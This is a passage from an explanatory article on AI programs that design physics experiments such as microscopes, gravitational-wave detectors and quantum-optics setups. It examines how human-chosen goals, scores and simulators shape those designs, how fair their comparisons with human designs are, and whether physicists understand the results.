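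The layout is easy to read from the settings. Only four of the nine beam splitters are on the path to the best detector. Two of them reflect 99.9 per cent of the light, so a builder could replace them with mirrors. A third transmits 99.9 per cent and could be left out. The fourth merges the beams from two lasers.

In the simulation, the glowing spot was 9.45 per cent smaller in area than with either standard STED or the 2003 technique, so it was only about 5 per cent narrower.

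STED users can already get a gain of this size by making the doughnut beam more intense. According to the preprint, the width of the spot is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio of the doughnut beam's intensity to the other beam's, so about 10 per cent more light in the doughnut would narrow the spot by 5 per cent. XLuminA could also change this ratio, through the beam splitter that merges the beams. The comparison therefore isolates the benefit of the new beam shapes only if the reference design used the same ratio.

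Rodríguez and colleagues argue that even a minor improvement on an established technique points to an unexplored physical idea. That is a fair reason to study the design, but a small gain can also come from better settings. They call the solution interesting "regardless of its physical realizability". They tested it only with the simplified formula for the molecules and did not simulate an image of a sample.

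They did include some laboratory imperfections: errors of up to 0.1 radians in the modulators and wave plates, misalignments of up to 0.1 millimetres and 1 per cent errors in the beam splitters. The preprint left noise for later work, and the new design's settings are the same as in the preprint, so the team probably added these errors after the search. A related paper, *Automated discovery of large-scale, noise-robust experimental designs in super-resolution microscopy*, describes a search that adds random noise at every step, which favours designs that tolerate it.

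### Work since 2024

No laboratory is known to have built XLuminA's new design. More recent work has mostly improved parts of existing microscopes or automated their operation. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Surpassing the diffraction limit via a vectorial Debye integral neural network*, left the layout unchanged and used a neural network to choose the polarisation of the light entering a strong lens. Their focus is 0.367 wavelengths wide, or about 195 nanometres for green light. Hörl (2026), in *A flexible framework for automated STED super-resolution microscopy*, presents software that runs STED microscopes automatically, also without changing their layout.

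### Entangled electrons

A transmission electron microscope sends fast electrons through a thin sample. Their wavelength is only a few thousandths of a nanometre, so the microscope can show individual atoms. The main problem with biological samples is that the electrons destroy them. Even-Haim, Nussinson and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Metrology in Transmission Electron Microscopy*, put the limit for high-resolution images of frozen samples at about 20 electrons per square ångström, an area roughly the size of an atom.

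These samples mainly shift the phase of the electron waves. If N electrons pass through one pixel of the image, the uncertainty in the measured phase is at best

Δφ = 1 / (2√N)

With 20 electrons, this is 0.11 radians, often as large as the shift itself. Biologists can average images of thousands or even millions of identical molecules, but they can't do this for a unique object such as a slice of a cell.

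Entangling the electrons could reduce the uncertainty to as little as 1/N, or 0.05 radians for 20 electrons. Matching that with unentangled electrons would take five times the dose. A quantum-enhanced microscope could therefore produce a clearer image with the same damage, or an equally clear image with less damage.

Even-Haim and colleagues propose doing this by entangling the electrons. Each electron travels along two paths at once. Both paths first run through narrow metal channels that together act as a capacitor, and then only one path goes through the sample. The voltage between the channels depends on how many electrons are in each, and it shifts the phase of every electron. The resulting entanglement reduces the noise in the phase measurement, much as squeezed light does in LIGO. The proposal is theoretical, and people rather than an AI system devised it. Even-Haim and colleagues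 report that nobody has yet demonstrated a quantum improvement in electron interferometry by any method.

Preimesberger, Bogdanov and colleagues in Haslinger's group in Vienna took an earlier experimental step in *Experimental Verification of Electron-Photon Entanglement* (2025). They sent electrons through a silicon membrane 50 nanometres thick, where an electron occasionally emits a photon. They put a striped mask in the photons' path and recorded the electrons with a camera. When they kept only the electrons whose partner photon had passed through the mask, the stripes appeared in the electron image.

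The team repeated this for the particles' momentum. Without entanglement, the product of the squared uncertainties in position and momentum cannot be less than 1. The team measured at most 0.502 ± 0.047, about ten standard deviations below that limit. This proves that the electrons and photons were entangled, but the experiment did not reduce the dose a sample needs.

Another 2025 experiment, *Observation of quantum entanglement between free electrons and photons*, points to entanglement swapping as a possible next step, which would turn electron–photon pairs into entangled electrons. PyTheus has already found an alternative to swapping for photons. This lends some support to Haslinger's suggestion, reported by KopalniaWiedzy.pl, that programs could help where people have little experience. No AI-found design for a quantum-enhanced electron microscope is known yet, even in simulation.

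AI already tunes ordinary electron microscopes. *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II* (2024) describes a Bayesian optimiser that corrects lens errors in minutes instead of hours. Its developers tested it on three microscopes.

A search for new designs would need a suitable simulator. *A versatile generalized digital twin for Electron Microscopy* (Pfeifer, Lupini and Hoglund, 2026) describes one that predicts the beam's path through a microscope and helps users find lens settings for new kinds of measurement. Rodríguez and colleagues expect that XLuminA could also simulate electron beams, because the equation for electron waves closely resembles one for light. A simulator for designing experiments with entanglement would also have to calculate the joint quantum state of several particles, as MELVIN does for photons.

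## How people set the goals, the limits and the standard of comparison

Before each of these searches began, people chose the scientific question, set the material limits and decided how to measure a design's quality. Adrien describes these three decisions as the human part of the work. AI-Mandel is a partial exception because its language models proposed the goals, but researchers still picked the seven ideas they thought most promising. People also choose the baseline that a program has to beat.

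### What each program had to beat

| Case | Who chose the goal | Score | Main limits | Baseline | Gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-photon, three-level state (MELVIN) | Vienna group | Right type of entanglement | Available parts, six light paths | None; the group's own attempts had failed | First known design | Built |
| Entangling independent photons (PyTheus) | Krenn's group | Match with the target state | No source shared by the two final photons | Entanglement swapping (1993) | Fewer requirements | Built |
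| Recipes for families of states (meta-design) | Arlt's team, using states from earlier physics | Match with the target states | Photon-pair sources only | No known recipe for 16 of 20 families | Two new recipes | Calculated |
| Gravitational-wave layouts (Urania) | Krenn and colleagues | Strain noise in a chosen band | Path length, mirror mass, light power | Re-tuned LIGO Voyager | 2.2 to 5.3 times at the best frequency | Simulated |
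| Detector sites (IfoScout) | Lanchares and colleagues | Arm length, minus penalties | Terrain, villages, rivers | Advanced LIGO | 2.3 to 5.9 times the range | Simulated |
| SHiP muon shield | SHiP team | Few muons, little iron | Space, engineering | Manual tuning | Better, amount not stated | Later redesigned; not built |
| Calorimeter (reinforcement learning) | Qasim's team | Energy resolution | Sensor budget | Simple layout | 25% instead of 34% for hadrons at 50 GeV | Simulated |
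| Neutrino antenna (GENETIS) | GENETIS team | Simulated neutrinos detected | 15-centimetre hole | ARA's existing antenna | 11% | Simulated |
| Stellarator shapes (CHORD) | Two Proxima Fusion researchers | Meeting physics limits | Twist, mirror ratio, magnetic well | Averaging two designs | Up to 81% valid shapes instead of 28% | Simulated |
| Light microscope (XLuminA) | Krenn's group | Small, bright spot | Parts on the virtual table | STED and the 2003 sharp focus | 9.45% smaller area | Simulated |
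| Microwave waveguide (PhysKit agent) | Maryland group | Field strength at the sample | Track width, board size, one amplifier | Agent's own first round | 2.7 times | In manufacture, October 2026 |

"Better than a human design" means something different in almost every field. In quantum optics, it means producing a state that nobody knew how to make, or needing fewer ingredients than the known method. In gravitational-wave detection, it means less noise than a planned detector has in the same simulation. In particle physics, the programs' designs beat a hand-tuned shield and some simple layouts that no expert had optimised. GENETIS used a real device as its baseline but compared the antennas in a simulator. The fusion case compared the program only with another way of generating shapes, not with a human design.

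Wherever the table shows a gain in precision, the University of Vienna's claim of "more precise results" rests on a simulation.

### How the score decides the winner

One gravitational-wave detector could have half as much noise as another below 100 hertz but 10 per cent more above that frequency. Physicists searching for black holes from the earliest stars, at 10 to 30 hertz, would choose the first detector, while those searching for the aftermath of neutron star collisions, at 800 to 3,000 hertz, would choose the second.

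In the broad band from 20 to 5,000 hertz, whether A or B has less noise depends on how the researchers space the 100 frequencies at which the program calculates it. With equal steps, only two of the frequencies are below 100 hertz, and A averages about 8 per cent more noise than B. If each frequency is a fixed multiple of the one before, 29 are below 100 hertz, and A averages about 12 per cent less noise than B. Both figures average the logarithm of the noise, as the real searches do. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues used the second spacing.

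Krenn and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two of their real designs. They calculated how far away each could detect the merger of two black holes of equal mass. The general-purpose design outperformed Voyager mainly for black holes below 70 times the Sun's mass, while the design for 10 to 30 hertz extended the detection range for heavier ones.

The price of construction can also change the ranking. For the Páramo Leonés site, IfoScout's three networks have detectors with ranges of 696, 843 and 1,160 megaparsecs, which need 10.6, 13.5 and 26.3 kilometres of tunnel. A simple score would be the range minus a penalty for each kilometre of tunnel:

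| Penalty per kilometre of tunnel | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megaparsecs | 484 | 573 | **633** |
| 40 megaparsecs | 271 | **302** | 107 |
| 60 megaparsecs | **59** | 32 | −420 |

Each network ranks first at one of these prices. Even without a price, the ranking depends on how success is defined. Network 1 has the greatest range per kilometre of tunnel and network 3 the smallest. But the number of detectable events grows roughly with the cube of the range, and scoring the networks by the volume of space within range per kilometre of tunnel reverses the order.

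The size of a penalty also determines how strictly a program enforces a limit. When Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues optimised interferometers, exceeding a power limit added at least 10 to a loss based on logarithms, so a design would have had to become at least 22,000 times as sensitive to make up for it. In ADAPT, the penalty for twice the permitted power is only 0.5, and a gain in sensitivity of more than about 3.2 times would outweigh it.

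Krenn and colleagues list a limit of 2 kilowatts for light passing through an optical element, but their penalty formula uses a threshold of 5 kilowatts. They don't explain the difference. A search that used the higher threshold could return designs that exceed the stated limit.

### High scores for the wrong reason

An optimiser improves its score, whether or not that score reflects what its users want. In the clearest documented case, from the gravitational-wave search, Krenn and colleagues evaluated designs at too few frequencies, and Urania found layouts with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. A resonance makes a detector more sensitive, but only close to one frequency. With five test frequencies between 20 and 5,000 hertz and resonances 1 hertz wide, a design could get an excellent score while working well in only 0.1 per cent of the band. With 100 test frequencies,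 it would need 100 resonances in the right places, which is much harder to arrange.

**A missing constraint** has a more obvious effect. The first detector searches had no limits and produced enormous, incomprehensible machines. Lanchares and colleagues note that their optimiser would keep lengthening the arms if nothing stopped it. Something similar could happen with arrays of gamma-ray detectors. Science 2.0's *Toward Artificial Intelligence Assisted Design Of Experiments* describes a simulation in which a program moved detectors on a high plateau in Chile further apart, because a wider array intercepts more particle showers. This improved the simulated results, but a wider array also needs more land and cable, so the score has to include their cost for the program to find a sensible size.

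**An error or gap in the simulator** is harder to notice. Urania's short cavities with 10-gram mirrors scored well partly because the score left out thermal noise. The simulator also leaves out the defects in real mirror coatings, which limit how wide a beam can usefully be, and IfoScout's safety margin for the mirrors makes up for this. The researchers suggest that a project's coating specialists choose the margin.

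Surrogate models add errors of their own. A search that follows a neural network's gradients tends to find designs that the network misjudges, much as researchers can construct images that fool an image classifier. SPROUT repeatedly retrains its surrogate model to correct these errors.

Extreme sensitivity to small imperfections can make a design useless even if the simulator is right. SPROUT's interferometers carry this risk because a single setting can make an enormous difference. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also gave every component the lowest light loss they considered possible with current technology, so a builder would have to achieve that in every component at once.

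Papers on experiment design rarely report such failures in detail. The few examples include the cases above, the control sequence W_rev and the lucky antenna scores. Failures may be more common than this suggests, since papers usually describe the search that worked and leave out earlier attempts. Some strange results are also correct, such as the MELVIN solution that Krenn first took for a bug.

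### Putting imperfections into the score

Krenn and colleagues tested how well their finished designs tolerated small errors. They made 100 random changes to each design at each of three error sizes, from 0.1 down to 0.001 per cent, and re-adjusted the detector after every change. Without the re-adjustment, the test would reject designs that a laboratory could easily correct.

The same test could be part of the score. Suppose a design has a noise level of 1 with perfect parts, but 5 if one mirror reflects slightly too much or too little light. A second design has noise levels of 1.5 and 1.6 in the same situations. The ordinary score favours the first design. If the three cases are equally likely, the average noise is 3.7 for the first design and 1.6 for the second, so a score based on the average would favour the second.

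With 100 imperfect copies of every candidate, however, a search that took 1.5 million processor-hours would take about 150 million. Adding new random errors at each step of the search, as in the later work on microscopes, takes less computing time because each step still needs only one simulation.

### Several goals and a second simulator

With a Pareto front, planners don't have to decide in advance how much extra range would justify another tunnel. All three IfoScout networks could be on the front, since each gains range only by adding tunnels. Planners can see how many more tunnels a given gain in range would require before they decide. Vischia describes the alternative, a loss with one term for the physics and another for the cost, in which designers can choose how heavily to penalise cost. People decide what to measure in either case, and a design that is impossible to control can still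 be on the Pareto front if none of the goals concerns control.

Checking a design in a second simulator can reveal programming errors and faulty approximations, and it works best if the two programs are independent. The differentiable simulator that Krenn (2025) co-developed closely follows Finesse, so it is not fully independent. If both programs give the same result, an error in the code is less likely, but they may share assumptions about the physics. The new simulator also treats light as plane waves, so it cannot show what happens when a real beam becomes distorted. Testing a surrogate's designs in Finesse is limited in a similar way, since it corrects the surrogate's mistakes but not those of Finesse.

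### Designing for a simulator that may be wrong

Detector teams traditionally handle uncertainty by having experts choose a few plausible bad scenarios and check that the design would still work in them. Figalli and colleagues think this can miss unexpected combinations of problems. They propose making uncertainty part of the search, and they distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty.

The first is random variation that physicists can describe statistically, such as fluctuations in a detector's signals. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only a design's average reward, whereas *distributional* reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible reward is. The program can then optimise a measure such as the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst results (for example, the worst 10 per cent).

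A design that scores 10 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the other has an average of 9. A second design that always scores 8 has a lower average, but its worst 10 per cent of runs average 8, compared with 0 for the first. A team that cannot repair its detector for ten years might prefer the second design.

The second kind of uncertainty is systematic error, meaning that the simulator itself may be wrong. *Distributionally robust* methods therefore consider a set of alternative models close to the simulator, called the ambiguity set. Figalli and colleagues measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance. For two probability distributions pictured as piles of sand, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. The ambiguity set contains every model within a distance ε of the simulator.

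The program then chooses each step of the design by this rule:

V(s) = max over a [ min over P ( r + γ × average of V(s′) ) ]

Here s is the partly finished detector, a is a possible next step, such as adding a sensor, and s′ is the detector after that step. V is the value of a partial design, r is the immediate reward, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. P is any model in the ambiguity set. Figalli and colleagues compare the rule to a game in which the designer picks the best step and an opponent then picks the least favourable model in the set.

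In a simplified example, one calorimeter design scores 100 if the simulator correctly predicts the average depth of particle showers, and loses 10 points for each centimetre of error. A second design scores 90 and loses only 2 points per centimetre. If ε is 1 centimetre, the worst scores are 90 and 88, so the first design ranks higher. If ε is 2 centimetres, they are 80 and 86, so the second does. The ranking changes when ε is 1.25 centimetres.

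Someone therefore has to choose ε, and may choose too high a value. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that an ambiguity set that is too large includes implausible models and leads to overly cautious decisions. The paper proposes adjusting the set with data not used to train the model. For a detector that doesn't exist yet, such data would have to come from prototypes or similar instruments.

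Engineers have seldom used these methods to design hardware, according to *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025), though it cites experiments where robust designs performed well even in scenarios missing from the original model. Figalli and colleagues present the approach as a direction for future work and do not report a detector designed this way. According to Anzalone, they propose the detectors for CERN's planned Future Circular Collider as a long-term test.

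### Whether the comparisons are fair

A fair comparison would give the human design and the program's design the same components, limits and opportunity to improve. Among the searches for better sensors, the comparison with the re-tuned Voyager comes closest. But Voyager had to keep its layout and had just over 50 settings to adjust, while the program could use a grid with up to 463 settings. Krenn and colleagues don't say how much computing time Voyager's tuning took.

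IfoScout's comparison is much less equal because the new detectors have longer arms. Lanchares and colleagues also give a range of 347 megaparsecs for A+, the upgraded LIGO. The smallest new detector reaches 449 megaparsecs, 2.3 times the range of Advanced LIGO but only 1.3 times that of A+. However, A+ includes better technology that the new designs did not use.

Data analysis can also bias a comparison in the other direction, making a new detector look worse than the old one because the software hasn't been adapted to it. The physicist Jan Kieseler illustrates this with a program that counts trucks in photographs by looking for white areas 300 pixels wide. Adding a lens to the camera changes the trucks' size in the picture, so the program counts none. The lens may be an improvement, but nobody can tell until someone adapts the software.

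In *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend optimising hardware and software together when the two affect each other. Suppose that a detector and its software find 70 per cent of the interesting events. Replacing only the hardware lowers this to 60 per cent, and replacing only the software lowers it to 65 per cent, but replacing both raises it to 90 per cent. A team that changes one at a time would keep the old system. Dorigo and colleagues measure this loss by dividing the result of joint optimisation by the average result of step-by-step optimisation, which here gives 90/70, or about 1.3.

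The best defence of the existing comparisons is that people had a long head start. Aephraim Steinberg told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people have thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new that a program finds is something they all missed. Counts of processor hours leave out that work. Holding Voyager's layout fixed is also reasonable if the purpose is to test whether another layout is better. If physicists mainly want new ideas, an exactly equal comparison matters less. Klimesch presents AI search as a complement to human design, with different biases.

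The best objection to Steinberg's argument is that the thousands of human experts were solving a harder problem than the program. Voyager's designers needed a detector that people could build, control and maintain, and that would be useful for many kinds of signal, while the program only had to minimise a few kinds of noise in a chosen band. Some of the program's advantage may come from ideas, such as filtering the output light, that experts knew about but had left out for practical reasons.

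In a more convincing test, experts would have the same score, simulator and list of components, and several months to find their own layout. MELVIN's first task came closest, because the Vienna group had spent weeks on the same problem before the program solved it. Nobody has reported such a test for gravitational-wave detectors. The comparison with the re-tuned Voyager is fair evidence that a different layout can do better in the simulation, but it cannot show that the program designs better than the people who planned Voyager.

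## Understanding designs that nobody expected

A design program returns a layout, its settings and a score, but doesn't explain why the design performs well. Physicists therefore want to know whether it works, why it works, and whether they can use the idea in other experiments. A laboratory can confirm that a design works without knowing why, and even a design that people fully understand may contain no idea they can reuse.

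| Design | Does it work? | Do people know why? | Have they used the idea elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELVIN's crystals with overlapping paths | Yes, in related experiments | Yes | Yes, in later design programs |
| PyTheus's alternative to entanglement swapping | Yes, in the laboratory | Yes | Yes, in new designs for larger states |
| General-purpose gravitational-wave detector | In simulation | Largely | No known case |
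| Detector for neutron star collisions | In simulation | Only for a simplified version | No known case |
| Most other designs in the Detector Zoo | In simulation | Little or nothing published | No known case |

### Four ways of finding the reason

**Pruning** removes parts that a design does not need, which leaves less to explain. It shows which parts matter but not what they do, so after pruning their gravitational-wave detectors, Krenn and colleagues also changed the physics in the simulator. They gave the supernova detector's mirrors infinite mass so that light could no longer move them. Comparing this simulation with the original showed that light pressure was amplifying the signal. They also replaced the general-purpose detector's unusual arms with Voyager's. The response did not change, which ruled out the arms as the source of the detector's gain.

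A pruned design may perform worse than the one the search found. The researchers gave up half the sensitivity of the neutron star detector to make it simpler, so their explanation doesn't cover what the discarded parts contributed. Even the simplified version is the least intuitive of the three they analysed, partly because one of its lasers enters through a recycling mirror instead of an arm. The order of pruning can also affect which parts remain. If two parts do the same job, the software can remove either one but then has to keep the other, so the remaining part may be no more important than the one removed.

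**A readable representation** makes solutions easier to interpret from the start. In PyTheus's graphs, physicists can see some consequences just by looking. For example, suppose they add a source between paths a and d to the finished square of four sources. This would not introduce an unwanted combination, because the other two photons would have to come from a source between b and c, and there isn't one.

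This works well for photon pairs because each source joins exactly two paths. A diagram of a gravitational-wave detector shows where the light goes, but the noise also depends on frequency, mirror masses and phases. To keep their diagrams legible, Krenn and colleagues leave out the cavities' small offsets from resonance, although these offsets can change how a detector responds.

A general program covers a whole family of experiments, and its repeated lines show how the experiments grow. In the University of Tübingen's announcement, Krenn doubted that his group had understood all of its earlier AI solutions. The announcement says the new approach is faster but gives no timings. The approach has produced only two new recipes so far, and even a readable program can fail for larger experiments. Someone also has to explain why the repeated pattern produces the right state.

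**Comparison with known physics** led to the explanation of the general-purpose detector, whose filter cavity uses a technique physicists had proposed decades earlier. But a resemblance can mislead. At very low frequencies, the detector's quantum noise behaves like that of a speed meter, an instrument that measures how fast its mirrors move instead of where they are. When Krenn and colleagues removed the optics that process the outgoing light, the response became that of an ordinary LIGO-type detector, so the resemblance came from how the design reads out the light.

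This method works only when researchers already know the principle. They could miss an idea published in another field, and they would have nothing to compare an entirely new principle with. The four methods work best together. Pruning made the detector simple enough to study, known physics suggested an explanation, and further simulations tested it.

### Does anyone understand the detector designs?

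The German magazine Spektrum introduces an article by claiming that an AI model has found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, but that nobody understands why it works. But Krenn and colleagues wrote that they identified the working principles by simplifying their designs.

Spektrum's introduction mentions one design without identifying it. The best-known candidate is the general-purpose detector with the three-kilometre filter, which Quanta Magazine described in 2025. If Spektrum meant that one, the claim is wrong. Adhikari did say he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him, but an explanation and simulations supporting it have been public since December 2023.

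Krenn and colleagues explain in detail three simplified designs, about 5 per cent of the 59 in their collection. Their abstract is less precise and could give the impression that they explained all 59. They also looked at some of the other designs and found that the vast majority of those had the same unusual arms, but this does little to explain why those designs perform well.

Spektrum's claim is closer to the truth for the rest of the collection. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reported in 2025 that many of the program's tricks and techniques were still "completely alien" to the researchers. Physicists have explained several of the quantum-optics designs in full, so Spektrum's broader headline, that AI delivers solutions people do not understand, is wrong as a general statement.

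Krenn and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract that their analysis had uncovered "entirely new physics ideas", but the three explanations support a more modest claim. The general-purpose detector mainly combines known techniques. The supernova detector's amplifier is, according to the preprint, a new generalisation of the optical spring, an effect that physicists had already studied in LIGO's layout. The unexplained designs may contain newer ideas, but nobody can tell until someone analyses them.

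### What counts as understanding

Philosophers have disagreed about whether a theory of science should cover understanding. Carl Hempel, who did influential work on scientific explanation, considered understanding a subjective by-product of research. Lord Kelvin's test for understanding something in physics was whether he could make a mechanical model of it.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, chose a more practical account by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. It has two criteria:

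- People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

The graph with the extra source meets the second criterion because a physicist can tell, without calculating any amplitudes, that the source adds no unwanted combination. A physicist who has to run Finesse to predict a detector's behaviour does not yet understand the detector in this sense, even if the simulation is accurate.

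Krenn and colleagues also distinguish understanding from discovery. A program might find the world's best battery material, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could apply the underlying principle elsewhere without a computer. Florian Marquardt, a theoretical physicist who also uses AI in his research, made a similar point in the Max Planck Society's magazine, Max Planck Research (2024). He suggested that an AI might show understanding by recognising that a concept from one context applies in another.

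*AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) describes a panel discussion at which the physicist Anne L'Huillier gave an example from her own field. Atoms in intense laser light emitted unexpected bursts at much higher frequencies. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but she did not count that as understanding, which she described as "an intuition and an image". The advance came with a simplified model that let physicists picture extremely short pulses of light and then try to produce them in the laboratory.

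In a 2022 paper, Krenn and colleagues describe three ways computers can contribute to understanding. A computer can act as a microscope that reveals what experiments cannot yet show, or as a source of inspiration whose surprising results people then explain. It could also become an "agent of understanding" that does the explaining itself. The researchers asked dozens of scientists for examples and found none of the third kind. MELVIN and Urania are sources of inspiration, because people worked out the principles behind their designs.

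The paper gives two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine has understood something:

1. It recognises characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and uses them in a new context.
2. It transfers its understanding to a human expert.

They also propose a test in which a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish between the quality of their explanations in a range of contexts, the teacher has understood the theory.

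Passing this test would be more impressive with a new idea than with a textbook one. A language model might explain the standard theory of LIGO well because its training data contained many explanations of it. A better challenge would be to find the principle behind one of the unexplained detectors in the Zoo and teach it to a physicist, who would then predict the effect of a change to the layout before anyone simulated it. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that their test will not always give a clear result. They also leave aside whether the explanation has to be true, since some philosophers argue that false theories can produce real understanding.

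*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) questions whether a machine has to understand anything itself to bring new understanding to people, and treats the ability to communicate as the essential requirement. MELVIN supports the doubt about understanding, because it led physicists to path identity without understanding it. But MELVIN didn't explain anything either. It only supplied a setup that people could study, so communication is essential only if a readable design counts as communication.

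### Whether a working instrument needs an explanation

According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, Krenn said that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". Path identity is the best evidence for his view, because understanding it led to the graphs used in later, faster programs, while an unexplained setup would have solved only one problem.

But some designs may have no underlying principle to find. A design can score well because of many small adjustments, just as re-tuning Voyager brought large gains without a new layout. Physicists might then spend months analyzing it and learn only that the settings work well together. People can also learn from solutions they don't fully understand. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that today's top chess players are stronger than any earlier generation, partly because they study programs' moves,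 which they cannot always follow. But physicists cannot build thousands of gravitational-wave detectors to try out an idea, the way chess players can play thousands of games.

In *AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 feature for Physics World, Claire Malone considers what would follow if AI produced discoveries that nobody understood. She recalls the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives "42" as the answer to the ultimate question, although nobody knows what the question was. She worries that physicists could accumulate correct answers and lose their sense of which questions are worth asking.

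This comparison only partly fits experiment design, because people write the objective function and know what they asked for. They may still have asked for the wrong thing, as when Urania exploited the gaps between test frequencies. Understanding a design can reveal such a mistake.

Many of Malone's examples are also neural networks that analyse data, which are hard to understand for a different reason than detector designs are. A trained network can contain millions of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. In a detector design, each number describes a familiar property, such as a mirror's mass, and physicists can simulate the light at every point, but they lack a short explanation of how the parts work together.

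Other scientists put reliable results first. The theoretical physicist David Sutherland told Malone that reproducibility mattered more to him than interpretability. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, compared the situation to growing protein crystals. According to Mihai, he said that researchers may find conditions that work without knowing why, and that trust in AI starts with testing. By the same reasoning, a microscope that repeatedly produces sharper images of known samples is a better microscope, even if nobody can explain its beam pattern.

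This is a good argument for equipment that laboratories can build and test cheaply. A team could assemble a new quantum-optics setup in a few weeks or months and find out whether it works. With a gravitational-wave detector, a team would have to spend years on construction before it could make the decisive measurement. According to Max Planck Research, people tend to be cautious about radical changes when an experiment costs billions.

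Understanding how a design works helps physicists check the simulator before they build anything. If they know that a detector relies on cancelling radiation-pressure noise, they can calculate how much light loss the cancellation can tolerate and test it on a small scale. An explanation would also help operators find faults later. Physicists would still need the full measurement, because a correct explanation of one mechanism may leave out another source of noise.

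Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, takes a middle position. She writes that a good scientific tool must be able to surprise its users, but that AI must also work within the habits that make understanding possible, such as approximation and the use of symmetry, or help physicists find better ones. Adhikari's first, unlimited searches met only the requirement to surprise.

### Skills

If programs take over more of the search, physicists will need other skills. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University thinks the most important will be taste, a sense of which problems are interesting. "Once you specify the problem clearly, the solution will be almost automatic," he said (APS News, *How are physicists feeling about AI?*, 2026). On a slide in the same session, he predicted that AI would keep getting better at physics and people would not (photograph in Chua, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*,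 2026).

In experiment design, however, it is hard to specify a problem clearly, and physicists need detailed knowledge of the equipment to see why a high-scoring design is useless.

Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale University, says physicists have not yet worked out which skills will remain essential. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she recalls that some American doctoral programmes once required students to read German because important papers were written in it. Some of today's requirements may disappear too. She works on the Mu2e experiment and welcomes AI that helps adjust its many settings, but has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude.

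Demers sees a possible benefit for students. New undergraduates in her group might once have spent five months preparing before they made a meaningful plot. If they spent less time getting access to data and fixing faulty code, they could start on the scientific questions earlier. But she considers it risky for inexperienced researchers to use a language model as a "thought partner", because they may not notice when it goes wrong.

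Malone raises the related problem that people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI may take over. Researchers needed such expertise to explain the general-purpose gravitational-wave detector. They had to know a decades-old theory, recognise it in an unfamiliar layout and think of simulations that could test the idea. A physicist who had only ever run the search program would probably have found this much harder.

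### Credit and responsibility

Demers also objects that language models learn from other people's work without properly crediting it. This objection applies directly to systems that use such models to propose experiments, but not in the same way to Urania, which does not learn from published texts.

Urania can rediscover a published idea. Krenn and colleagues could credit the earlier work on filtering a detector's output because they understood their design well enough to recognise the idea. An unexplained design could contain an old idea that nobody recognises, and so appear to be new.

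Who should get credit for the program's own contribution is also an open question. Krenn told Max Planck Research he was confident that within a few years an AI would supply the key idea for a discovery that wins a Nobel Prize. The magazine asks whether the AI or its creators could then receive the prize. People who wrote the program, chose the goal, explained the design or built the experiment may all have a claim.

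Demers told Quanta Magazine that the clearest point of agreement among physicists is that they are responsible for whatever they publish under their names. They may not understand every detail of a model, but they need a way to validate its results. At a town hall meeting reported by APS News, she listed the main parts of research, such as forming hypotheses, doing experiments and quantifying uncertainties, and said that "none of this changes with the adoption of AI".

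The American Physical Society (APS) already lets authors and reviewers for its journals use AI for tasks that include data analysis and scientific reasoning, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*. They must disclose which tool and version they used, what it did and what instructions they gave it.

Demers is leading work on a separate APS policy statement about AI in physics, which she and her colleagues expect to publish around spring 2027. APS explains on its website that a subcommittee drafts each statement and considers comments from other committees. The society's Panel on Public Affairs, which Demers chairs, votes on the draft before the APS Council and Board review it. The process can take up to a year, and the Council does not adopt every proposed statement.
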